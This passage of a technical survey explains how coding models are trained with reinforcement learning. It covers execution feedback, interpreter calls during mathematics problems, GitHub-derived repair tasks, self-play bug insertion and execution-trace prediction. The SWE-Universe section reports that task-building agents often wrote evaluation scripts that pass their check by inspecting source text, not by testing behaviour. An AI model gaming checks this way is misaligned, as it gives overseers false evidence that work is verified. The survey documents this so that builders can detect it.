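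5. PPO updates the weights.

The private tests are necessary because the feedback includes expected outputs, and public tests alone would reward a model for copying those outputs into its next program.

PPO needs a baseline, here a second network's prediction of the final reward from the dialogue so far. The network makes one prediction per turn, and the advantage of a response is the reward from that turn onwards minus the prediction. Suppose it predicts 0.1 before the first version of `median` and −0.3 after the failed public test. The repair that only adds the sort fails the private test on four numbers, so the reward is −1. Ignoring the penalty for drifting, the advantages are −1.1 for the first program and −0.7 for the repair. If the repair had also averaged the two middle values, the advantages would have been 0.9 and 1.3. The update would then have made the faulty first program more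 likely too, because it led to a success.

Gehring and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 12,659 hard competition problems from the CodeContests dataset. Each run took about 20 hours on 288 GPUs for the smaller model and 2,304 for the larger. The table shows the percentage of 165 test problems solved when the model may write three programs and submit one.

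| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback helped little or not at all at equal compute, as Olausson and colleagues had found with other models. After training, it raised the small model's score by six points and the large model's by ten. Feedback also raised the large model's score on HumanEval+, from 75.0% to 80.4%, although that model had trained only on contest problems.

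The trained model needs far fewer samples, but this is partly due to the starting model. AlphaCodium, a system that guides GPT-4 through a fixed series of steps, solved 29% of the test problems with five submissions chosen from 100 samples. The trained 70B model solved 40.1% with one submission from at most three samples. Before training, however, it solved about 27% with three samples, so most of the reduction in samples relative to AlphaCodium did not come from training. With 100 samples and ten submissions, training raised the 70B model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made its programs less varied, a concern that Yue and colleagues also raised about single-turn training.

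### Does the model use the feedback?

A model could do better over three turns without using the feedback, by writing three different programs. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with messages produced by a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The dialogue still ended when a program passed the real public tests.

With the false messages, the trained models repaired far fewer errors. Pass@1 fell, and it fell further when the models had more turns. But Pass@10 fell only slightly, because ten dialogues contain many varied attempts even if none of the repairs is targeted. Both explanations are therefore partly right, since training taught the models to make targeted repairs and also to change their programs more. Before training, the models often returned the same program after being shown its errors.

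An 8B model trained to write three programs in a row without seeing any results solved 10.9% of the test problems, hardly more than before training, while the same model trained with feedback solved 16.0%. Training without feedback also left out the rule that ends a dialogue once the public tests pass, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole difference.

Imitating successful dialogues did not produce the same skill. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 of them from the untrained 70B model and fine-tuned both models on them. Neither model improved on the test problems, where they scored 10.0% and 27.2%. Reinforcement learning can make failed repairs less likely, but this fine-tuning did nothing to discourage them because it trained the models only on the final, correct program in each dialogue.

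### Calling an interpreter in the middle of a mathematics problem

An interpreter is also useful when the answer is a number rather than a program. Language models make arithmetic errors in long calculations, and some problems are easiest to solve by checking every case. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model pauses its written reasoning to run a short program, then continues with the result.

In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), generation pauses when the model writes the marker that closes a block of code. A sandbox runs the code, and its output or error message goes into the text. The model then continues and may call the interpreter again before it answers. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for the code.

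The rollout includes the interpreter's output, which the model did not write. Trainers therefore exclude this output from the update with a loss mask, which multiplies each token's contribution by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if it came from outside. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, applies the rule to any tool, so the update counts reasoning, tool calls and final answers but not tool results or retrieved passages.

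In the `median` dialogue, both programs would count and the message "expected 3, got 1" would not. Without the mask, a successful rollout would make the model more likely to write such a message itself, when it should be waiting for a real one. The model still reads the masked text, so it can still learn how to respond to it. (Some methods do train a model to predict what the interpreter will return, but as a separate skill.)

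Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions in which code replaced some of the hand calculation, then trained it with PPO. They tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on solutions with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
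| Reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with an interpreter | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The text-only model also had its own fine-tuning first, which makes the comparison fairer. The interpreter version needed 400 training steps, while the text-only model needed more than 1,000, though a step can take longer when it has to wait for a sandbox.

During training, the model came to use code on nearly 98% of the problems and to call the interpreter earlier in its answers. Its programs grew to almost five times their original length, while its answers as a whole became 40% shorter. One problem asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before training, the model worked through the remainders by hand and got the wrong answer. Afterwards, it wrote a loop that tried the digits in turn. Some of the gain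 therefore comes from fast computation rather than better mathematical reasoning.

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) skipped the fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to pre-trained mathematics models. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points above a model trained in the same way without an interpreter. With one answer to each of the 30 problems, the difference is about four problems.

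Using an interpreter also slowed training in their experiments. An average training step took 118 seconds without an interpreter, 237 with one call allowed per answer and 288 with two. Allowing a second call raised average accuracy by about 2%. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the code failed to run did not help. They suspect the penalty encouraged programs too simple to be useful, which is a good reason to base the reward only on the final answer.

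Work in 2026 has mostly kept this design and addressed its weaknesses. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) builds its first training examples from calculation errors in an existing fine-tuning dataset, inserting a calculator call at each one. *AIR* (2026) applies the loop to questions about images. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes SimpleTIR, which stabilizes training by discarding any rollout with a turn that contains neither code nor a final answer.

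*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) identifies a way in which a final-answer reward can discourage tool use altogether. For a group of attempts at one problem, some right and some wrong, it shows that the total credit C given to tool calls is

C = (σ/ℓ)(z⁺ − z⁻).

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts, σ is the spread of the rewards and ℓ is the average length of a turn. Since σ and ℓ are positive, the sign depends only on the difference in brackets. If successful attempts average 20 tool-call tokens per turn and failed ones 50, the update makes tool calls less likely overall. But the failed attempts may contain more calls only because the model was stuck and kept trying, and some of those calls may have helped.

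### Rewarding individual turns

This is the credit assignment problem again, but across turns. As *TRACE* (2026) points out, GRPO with only a final reward gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, whether it found the decisive fact or discarded it. PPO's predictions vary by turn, but the `median` example showed that a faulty first program can still get credit for a good repair.

*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics processors, warns that rewarding the last or best turn encourages weak first attempts. Its own reward gives most weight to the first turn and treats later repairs as supplementary information. The RLEF results give this warning some support. The 8B model's score with independent programs fell from 11.8% to 9.7% while its score with feedback rose, although the 70B model improved on both. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained model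 did worse with a quarter of its turns, which is also consistent with the warning. *LEAP* (2026), also on graphics processors, ranks rollouts so that extra turns lose credit on easy problems, and reports better accuracy at every turn than ordinary multi-turn GRPO.

Scoring each turn directly is easiest when each turn produces a program. *COBALT* (2026) rewards every program with the fraction of hidden tests it passes. It justifies treating the turns separately with an assumption called one-step recoverability, under which the best possible advantage of a program a in situation s is

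A\*(s, a) = R(s, a) − max R(s, a′),

where the maximum is over all the programs a′ that the model could have written instead. A program that passes 40% of the tests when a perfect one was possible has an advantage of −0.6, and there is no further cost, because the model can still write the perfect program next turn. Training can then improve one turn at a time from recorded dialogues, without generating whole new ones after every update. The assumption is reasonable for contest problems, where a model can discard a bad program and start again. It is harder to defend for an agent whose early edits to a large project affect everything it does later.

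When a turn yields only a search result or an intermediate number, there is no program to test. For search agents, *TRACE* instead uses a frozen model to estimate how likely the known correct answer is after each tool result. Each turn's credit is the change in that estimate, δ_k = V(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k), so a search that raises the estimate gets positive credit even if the agent later goes wrong.

*Every Step Counts* (2026) directly compares its method, FineStep, with a final-outcome reward. FineStep was designed for writing SQL, but one experiment used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. On AIME 2024, the model scored 16.7% before training, 33.3% after GRPO with the final reward and 34.6% after FineStep. The 1.3-point difference is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam, and the paper calls the result preliminary. The experiment was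 also a weak test of turn-level rewards. FineStep had no intermediate results to score, so it could check only simple rules about each step, and the final answer kept a weight of 0.8 in the reward.

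## Building runnable tasks from real software projects

A contest problem comes with its tests, and the solution is usually a single file. An agent that repairs software projects needs much more for each practice task: the project's code from when the bug was present, the packages that code depends on, and tests that check whether the bug is gone.

Most of this material comes from GitHub, a site where developers store projects and their full history. A user reports a problem in an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and merge into the main code. If the pull request also adds a test, it and the issue together supply everything a task needs: the issue is the problem statement, the code change is a reference solution, and the test is the verifier.

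### From a merged change to a task

Suppose `median` belongs to a statistics library, and a user reports wrong answers for unsorted lists. A developer's pull request adds the missing sort and the test `assert median([5, 1, 3]) == 3`. A task builder then does the following:

1. Split the change into a fix patch (the sort) and a test patch (the new test). A patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove.
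2. Restore the library to its state before the merge and install it, with its dependencies, in a container.
3. Apply the test patch and run the tests. The new test should fail.
4. Apply the fix patch as well and run the tests again. The new test should now pass.

The builder saves the result as an image, a stored copy from which a trainer can start any number of identical containers. During training, the agent receives the issue and the old code but not the new test. The trainer runs the tests after the agent finishes editing.

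Comparing the two runs shows which tests are useful. Here are three that the library might contain:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 1, 3] gives 3 | fail | pass | fail-to-pass |
| [1, 2, 3] gives 2 | pass | pass | pass-to-pass |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2.5 | fail | fail | none |

A fail-to-pass test checks that the agent has solved the reported problem, and a pass-to-pass test checks that it has not broken anything else. A `median` that always returned 3 would pass the first test in the table but fail the second. The usual reward is binary and covers the tests of both types, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*

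This procedure proves only that the original fix can earn the reward, and the tests may still reject other correct fixes. The builder also has to remove later commits (saved changes) from the project's history because they may reveal the fix, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes.

### SWE-Universe, a worked case

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the largest published collection of this type. The team started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They dropped those that were very large or had no tests and prioritized those linked to an issue, which left about a million.

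A language model splits each pull request into its two patches. An agent then installs the project and writes a script called `evaluation.sh`, whose exit code indicates success or failure. Every program returns an exit code, a number, when it ends, so the same pipeline works for any programming language. The script can run the developers' tests or, if those are hard to run on their own, a new test that the agent writes.

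The agent has one command that applies the fix and another that removes it, so it can try its script on both versions of the code. The script must fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one. If it doesn't, the agent receives the result and tries again, for up to 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

An agent can write a script that satisfies the check without testing the code's behavior. For `median`, a script could search the source file for the word `sorted` with `grep`. It would fail on the old version and pass on the new one, but it would also pass if the word appeared only in a comment, and fail on a correct fix that used `xs.sort()`. A language model therefore reads every script during the loop and rejects any that only inspect the code's text.

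These shortcuts were common. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions for 85.0% of 320 test pull requests, but for only 77.8% when scripts that used shortcuts were excluded. A smaller model that the Qwen team trained for this job reached 78.4%, just two pull requests more. Its main advantage is that it is cheaper to run, which matters when there are a million projects to build.

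About three-quarters of the builds succeeded, giving 717,122 tasks. The team added 90,571 from pull requests without an issue, using the developer's description as the problem statement. The total is 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions and keeps far fewer tasks. Its pipeline runs a project's full test suite before and after the fix, repeats this three times, and keeps a task only if the results are the same each time. Three language models must also agree that the issue is clear enough to work from. About 580,000 candidates yielded 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Some candidates were probably lost because the pipeline works out how to install each project only once, for its most recent task, and older versions may need different dependencies.

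### Breaking code that works

Projects have a limited number of merged fixes with good tests. *SWE-smith*, by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), reverses the procedure by building one working environment per project and then inserting bugs into the project's code. Any change that makes a passing test fail becomes a task, and undoing the change is the reference solution. A language model writes the issue description from the change, one of the failing tests and the test output.

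They tried several ways to make bugs and compared four of them. For each of the four, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its successful attempts, using the same number for each method. The last column shows how many SWE-bench Verified tasks each fine-tuned model solved.

| How the bug arises | Changes that break a test | Cost per attempt | Solved after training |
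|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program makes random edits, such as changing an operator | 40.2% | 0¢ | 8.6% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
| A program combines several existing bugs | 96.9% | 0¢ | not tested |

The reported margins are about ±1.7 points, so the best three methods are indistinguishable. Asking a model to introduce a bug gave the weakest training data, perhaps because the typical bug was only a three-line edit. When a model rewrites a function and gets it wrong, the mistake is unintentional, as most real bugs are.

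Building the collection of 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work, although the money covered issue descriptions for only 10,000 of the bugs. The environments take up 295 GB because tasks from the same project share an image. SWE-Gym, an earlier collection presented in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), takes up 6 TB for 2,438 tasks.

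Meta's team also used random edits to make what *CWM* calls mutate-fix tasks. A program deletes part of a function, removes or reorders arguments, swaps two variables, drops an import or return statement, or replaces an operator. It keeps the edit if the function's tests then fail. Deleting the sort from a correct `median` would produce the bug in the running example. Mutate-fix tasks account for 45% of the 3 million agent sessions in Meta's mid-training data, and real GitHub issues account for the rest.

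### Scale and realism

Inserting bugs was once the only way to get tens of thousands of runnable tasks, but collections built from real changes are now larger. *R2E-Gym* (2025) builds its tasks from commits and generates many of the tests and problem statements. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reduced 6 million pull requests to 100,000 tasks, using three agents to set up the environment, write tests and describe the problem.

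| Collection | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | merged fixes | 2,438 | 11 |
| R2E-Gym, subset used for training | commits | 4,578 | 10 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | merged fixes | 32,079 | 3,617 |
| SWE-smith | mostly inserted bugs | 50,137 | 128 |
| Scale-SWE | merged changes | 100,000 | 5,200 |
| SWE-Universe | merged changes | 807,693 | 52,960 |

Inserting bugs still yields more tasks from a single project. SWE-smith has almost 400 tasks per project, compared with about 15 in SWE-Universe, so the method suits a company that wants to train a model on its own code.

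The realism of synthetic bugs is harder to measure. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn correct code into buggy code by reversing 13,407 real fixes. Three software engineers compared each resulting bug with a real one from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% for a version of the model that first describes the bug in words. The best result for SWE-smith's rewriting method was 51.8%. A rate above 50% means the engineers found synthetic bugs more believable than real ones, so the test measures plausibility more than realism.

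The synthetic tasks were also harder for four models, which solved 32% to 48% of them, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Verified looks easier than it is because some of its solutions have appeared in training data, and a generated issue may be hard to solve simply because it leaves out necessary information.

### One model that writes bugs and fixes them

Inserted bugs do not get harder as the model improves. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training one model in two roles. As the bug writer, the model receives a container with a project installed, works out how to run the tests, and breaks the code. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. As the fixer, it sees the original versions of those tests instead of an issue description and has to make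 them pass.

Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes enough tests fail and that every file it changes contributes to the failure. The bug writer's reward then depends on s, the fraction of attempts that fix the bug:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward for writing a bug is 0.775 if one in eight attempts fixes it, but only 0.1 if half do. The best strategy is therefore to write bugs that the fixer can solve, but only rarely. Failed repairs also become new tasks, because they leave the code broken in ways that resemble programmers' mistakes.

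Self-play added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro when training started from Meta's Code World Model before its reinforcement learning. It outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written issues throughout training, even though the fixer had trained without any written issues. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse, which suggests that a changing supply of tasks helps. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without further guidance, the bug writer made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

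A later attempt to reproduce the method produced a much smaller gain. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran their own implementation on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, starting from 101 issues. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, which is about as much as scores vary between evaluation runs. They also separately tested 63 generated bugs, with four repair attempts on each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3, so GRPO could learn only from the 13 bugs where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

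A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on repairs from the bugs it solved reliably, then applied reinforcement learning to the bugs it solved only some of the time, and reached 31.7%. Plain self-play could have done so little because they used a small pool of issues and a different starting model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the original result, but it does show that a valid bug is often useless for training.

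### Getting projects to run

Installing a project is often the hardest step. Its instructions may be out of date, or it may need an old version of a package that conflicts with another package. Meta's team gave an agent the project's documentation and had it install the code and get the tests running. The team also reused the scripts that many projects run on GitHub to build and test every change. These scripts are more reliable than written instructions because developers quickly notice when a script breaks. Together the two methods produced over 35,000 container images.

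Languages other than Python add problems. C and C++ code must be compiled, so the pipeline has to rebuild the project after applying a fix. Otherwise, the tests run the old program and the fix seems to do nothing. Test tools also print results in different formats, and Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model write programs to read them. The Qwen team's builder succeeded on 85% of Python pull requests but only 57.5% of those in C or C++. SWE-Universe has 202,302 Python tasks and 37,228 in C or C++.

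Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. They may depend on timing, the network or test order. A flaky test adds noise to the reward, which is why SWE-rebench V2 repeats its runs. Slow tests delay every rollout, so SWE-smith discards any bug that makes the tests run for more than two minutes. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a five-minute limit during training, compared with 30 minutes in the official SWE-bench evaluation. If time runs out, even a correct fix gets no reward.

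Running many containers at once can crash the software that manages them. Each step of DeepSWE's training used 64 tasks with eight rollouts each, so it started 512 containers. Several experiments running in parallel brought the total to thousands, which crashed Docker. The developers then spread the containers across a cluster of machines, each with about 200 processor cores and over 6 TB of fast storage for the images. The final run took six days on 64 H100 GPUs.

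Meta runs short programs, such as contest solutions, on a separate service that executes tens of thousands of snippets per second. Rollouts on whole projects are slower and can take up to 128 turns each. If every rollout had to finish before the next update, most of the GPUs would sit idle while the slowest rollouts ran.

Meta's training is therefore asynchronous. Worker GPUs generate rollouts continuously, while trainer GPUs update the model and send the workers new weights after every four updates. A worker loads the new weights even in the middle of a rollout and then continues it. One rollout can contain text from several versions of the model, which makes the update less exact. To limit the mismatch, the trainers discard any rollout whose latest text came from a version more than 100 updates old.

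### Choosing tasks by solve rate

Rollouts on whole projects take too much compute to waste on groups where every rollout gets the same reward, so trainers look for tasks that are likely to give mixed results. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight rollouts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Solve rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
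| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 40% | 98% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 95% | 34% |

Meta's team ran the fine-tuned model at least 32 times on each task to estimate the task's solve rate, and removed tasks with a rate above 95%. The model never solved 5,700 of the roughly 12,600 tasks that remained. For these, the team put the hidden test in the prompt as a hint, which raised the solve rate to about 30%. The team stopped giving the hints later in training.

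In the second stage, the team kept only software and contest tasks with solve rates between 0.1 and 0.7. A task with a solve rate of 0.9 produces groups of mixed successes and failures as often as one with a rate of 0.1, so the range deliberately favours hard tasks. Later, the team sampled harder software tasks more often, giving those solved 10–20% of the time over four times the weight of those solved 60–70% of the time.

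Filtering tasks by difficulty probably improves efficiency more than it improves the final result. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the bug writer for suitable difficulty was hardly better than rewarding any valid bug. A low solve rate can also mean that a task is broken rather than hard. Zhang and colleagues found faulty tests in many of the SWE-Gym tasks that their model never solved.

### What reinforcement learning on these tasks has gained

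Published scores are available for three open models, both before and after this kind of training. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python.

| Model | Software tasks used in training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained as DeepSWE | about 4,500 from R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| Code World Model, 32B | about 12,600 | SWE-bench Verified | 43% | 53.9% |
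| Qwen3-30B-A3B | a filtered selection from SWE-Universe (number not published) | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |

The gains are large, but the rows are not directly comparable. Meta trained on contest and mathematics problems at the same time, so software tasks may not account for all of its 11 points. But its starting score already included gains from earlier reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning data contained successful sessions from previous rounds. Without those sessions, the fine-tuned model solved almost nothing, since it could not keep to the format for using its tools. Such training therefore partly teaches a model how to operate its tools. The 42.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B is the highest point on its training curve, so it slightly overstates the result.

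*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar gain for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model solved 20% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 39%, without help from a stronger model.

The choice of tasks made a large difference to DeepSWE. Its developers also tried SWE-smith and SWE-Gym but saw little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed. SWE-smith had worked well for imitation, where a task too hard for the model in training can still supply a good example if a stronger model solves it. After fine-tuning on 5,016 successful sessions, most from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

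With enough examples, imitation alone can produce higher scores than the reinforcement learning described above. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* describes fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 71,498 sessions, after which it solved 64% of SWE-bench Verified, nearly three times its starting score. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning does not always help. DeepSWE's developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on sessions from Claude models and then applied reinforcement learning, but saw no improvement after 100 updates. Meta's model, however, improved from 43% to 53.9% with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on sessions that came partly from its own earlier versions.

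## Recording traces and teaching models to predict them

A trace of a three-line function gives a model something to learn from every line, and nobody has to write a test first. By contrast, an agent can spend a hundred turns on a software project and receive only a single pass or fail at the end. To learn from traces, the model is given a program and an input and trained to predict what happens when the program runs.

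### Hooking into the interpreter

Python has a built-in function for watching a program run, `sys.settrace`, which debuggers and coverage tools also use. The developer hands it a function of their own, the tracer, and the interpreter calls the tracer whenever something happens. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, describe the three things the tracer receives each time:

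- `frame` holds the current function call, with its local variables and source line.
- `event` says whether the interpreter is entering a function, about to run a new line, returning from a function or dealing with an error.
- `arg` holds extra data, such as the value that a function returns.

A working tracer takes only a few lines:

```python
import sys

def tracer(frame, event, arg):
    print(event, frame.f_lineno, frame.f_locals, arg)
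    return tracer

sys.settrace(tracer)
median([5, 1, 3])
sys.settrace(None)
```

For the faulty `median` from the opening section, it prints four records:

| Event | Source line | Local variables | `arg` |
|---|---|---|---|
| call | `def median(xs):` | xs = [5, 1, 3] | none |
| line | `m = len(xs)//2` | xs = [5, 1, 3] | none |
| line | `return xs[m]` | xs = [5, 1, 3], m = 1 | none |
| return | `return xs[m]` | xs = [5, 1, 3], m = 1 | 1 |

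The interpreter reports each line just before running it, so m is missing from the record for the line that sets it and appears in the next record.

A tracer for training data also needs rules about what to leave out. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trace calls into helper functions in the same file but not into imported libraries, because the model would then have to predict the behaviour of code it cannot see. They can also record the bytecode instructions in each line. Their tracer converts values to text with Python's `repr` function, which works for a list of three numbers but, as Beck and colleagues note, becomes impractical for very large objects.

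Another way to record traces is to insert print statements, which works in many languages. For *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a language model added 15 to 25 print statements to each file, in 14 languages. The pipeline ran every file three times and discarded about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or differed between runs. That left 1.3 million pairs of code and trace.

### Five ways to write down one run

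The same recording can become quite different training text:

| Format | The run of `median([5, 1, 3])` |
|---|---|
| Full state at each line | xs = [5, 1, 3]; then xs = [5, 1, 3], m = 1; then returns 1 |
| Changed variables only | xs = [5, 1, 3]; then m = 1; then returns 1 |
| One overwritten state | xs = [5, 1, 3], which the model replaces with xs = [5, 1, 3], m = 1, and then with the returned 1 |
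| Inline comments | `m = len(xs)//2  # m = 1` and `return xs[m]  # returns 1` |
| Prose | The list has three items, so m is 3//2, which is 1. The item at position 1 is 1, so the function returns 1. |

The choice hardly matters for a run this short. But if a loop runs 1,000 times over a list of 1,000 numbers, a full-state trace writes a million list entries, while a trace of changes writes the list once. Overwriting also writes the whole list at every step, but the model never has to read more than one old copy.

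Inline comments suit a model that reads a recorded trace rather than predicting one. NExT, a program repair method, uses them this way and shows only the first two passes and the last pass of each loop.

Prose is closest to the way models already reason. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) recorded about 15,000 runs with a debugging tool and had a larger model rewrite the traces as prose. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on either the raw traces or the prose. The model's average score on seven tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning was 56.7 before training, 36.4 after training on raw traces and 58.5 after training on prose.

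These tests did not measure execution prediction, so they don't show that raw traces are poor training data for it. Fine-tuning on ordinary solution code also lowered the average, to 47.2, so part of the drop probably came from training a reasoning model on text without written reasoning.

A model that explains a program by rewriting its trace can make mistakes, but it makes fewer than a model that explains the program without a trace. In a sample of 200 explanations, OpenAI's o3 judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of those based on traces and 73.0% of those written without them.

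### Answering with and without a trace

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared several formats on the same task, using a method they call Execution Tuning. They started with about 300,000 Python functions and generated inputs for them with Llama 3 8B and a fuzzer, a program that produces inputs partly at random. Dropping the inputs that caused errors left about six per function and over 1.5 million runs in total. All the expected outputs came from the interpreter.

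They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each format and tested its output prediction on CRUXEval.

| What the model writes before its answer | Correct on CRUXEval |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before fine-tuning) | 37.8% |
| Nothing (fine-tuned to answer directly) | 49.3% |
| Full state at each line | 78.7% |
| Changed variables only | 79.7% |
| One overwritten state | 73.3% |

The model scored about 30 percentage points higher when it wrote out a trace than when it answered directly. Writing a trace lets the model work through the run in small steps and refer back to earlier results, whereas answering directly requires it to work out the whole run in one prediction.

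The one-point gap between the two best formats amounts to only eight functions. The gap was larger on just under 100 MBPP functions with nested loops, whose runs were about seven times longer. There the trace of changes scored 77.4% and the full trace 64.5%.

Small errors add up over a run. The model with an overwritten state predicted 96.3% of single steps without any mistake, and its correct answers took 8.3 steps on average. If errors occurred at random, it would complete about 73% of runs of that length correctly (0.963^8.3), which is almost exactly its actual score. At the same rate, it would complete only about 2% of 100-line runs, yet it completed some that were far longer.

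### Why overwriting helps on long runs

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested three small functions that take many steps on large inputs. One counts the steps in a Collatz sequence, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The others are a four-bit binary counter and a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers. The table shows how many inputs each model got right.

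| Format | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full state at each line | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Changed variables only | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| One overwritten state | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

On the largest input, 3,038, the model with an overwritten state made 619 correct predictions in a row for Collatz and 14,055 for the counter.

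The other two trace formats get longer with every step. The model has to find the current value of each variable among hundreds of old ones, and a long enough run exceeds the model's limit of 8,192 tokens. With an overwritten state, the prompt contains only the code and one state, from which the model writes the next state, so step 14,000 is no harder to read than step 1.

Without the history, the state must include everything that affects the next step. In the loop `for c in ('a', 'b', 'a')`, the state c = 'a' could belong to the first pass or the third, and Python does not list a loop's position among the local variables. The tracer therefore reads the position from the interpreter's internal stack and writes it into the state. Loops over strings remain harder without a history, because the model has to count characters from the beginning at every step, while a full trace shows which character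 came last. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute most of the five-point gap on CRUXEval to this difficulty.

The model can also learn to skip ahead. One version predicts the state up to ten lines later and takes whichever jump it is most confident about. On Collatz, it matched the step-by-step version using 39% of the steps, but on the binary counter it got only one input right. It scored 60.8% on CRUXEval.

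### The traces behind the Code World Model

Meta's team applied the same idea on a much larger scale. *CWM* describes four kinds of trace data:

| Source | What the team ran or rewrote | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions | Python functions from online sources, on generated inputs | over 120 million functions |
| Contest programs | solutions written by Llama 3.1 70B, some correct and some not | 70,000 traces of 33,000 programs |
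| Software projects | the projects' own unit tests | over 21,000 container images and about 70,000 commits |
| Prose | traces of functions and contest programs | 75 million and 110,000 descriptions |

The team started with 262,000 contest solutions. They discarded traces with more than 10,000 line events or over one megabyte of data, which left about one program in eight. This keeps the training text manageable but removes the longest runs.

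Tests in a software project may call functions that call many others. The team cut recordings of these tests into traces of single function calls and randomly chose whether to include the steps inside a nested call. Each trace also needs the relevant source code, which may come from several files.

Each record holds the local variables as a JSON dictionary, followed by the line of code about to run. Two dots replace any value that hasn't changed since the previous record. In the trace of `median`, the third record contains `{"xs": "..", "m": "1"}` and then `return xs[m]`. The tokenizer reserves special tokens to mark the start of a record, the type of event, the line of code and the returned value.

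The model predicts the lines of code as well as the variables, so it also has to work out which branch the program takes.

For the prose version, Qwen3-32B rewrote the traces, and the team dropped any description that ended with the wrong output. Prose can skip repetitive loop iterations and state a step's purpose. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes the same kind of rewriting, based on about 30 million functions.

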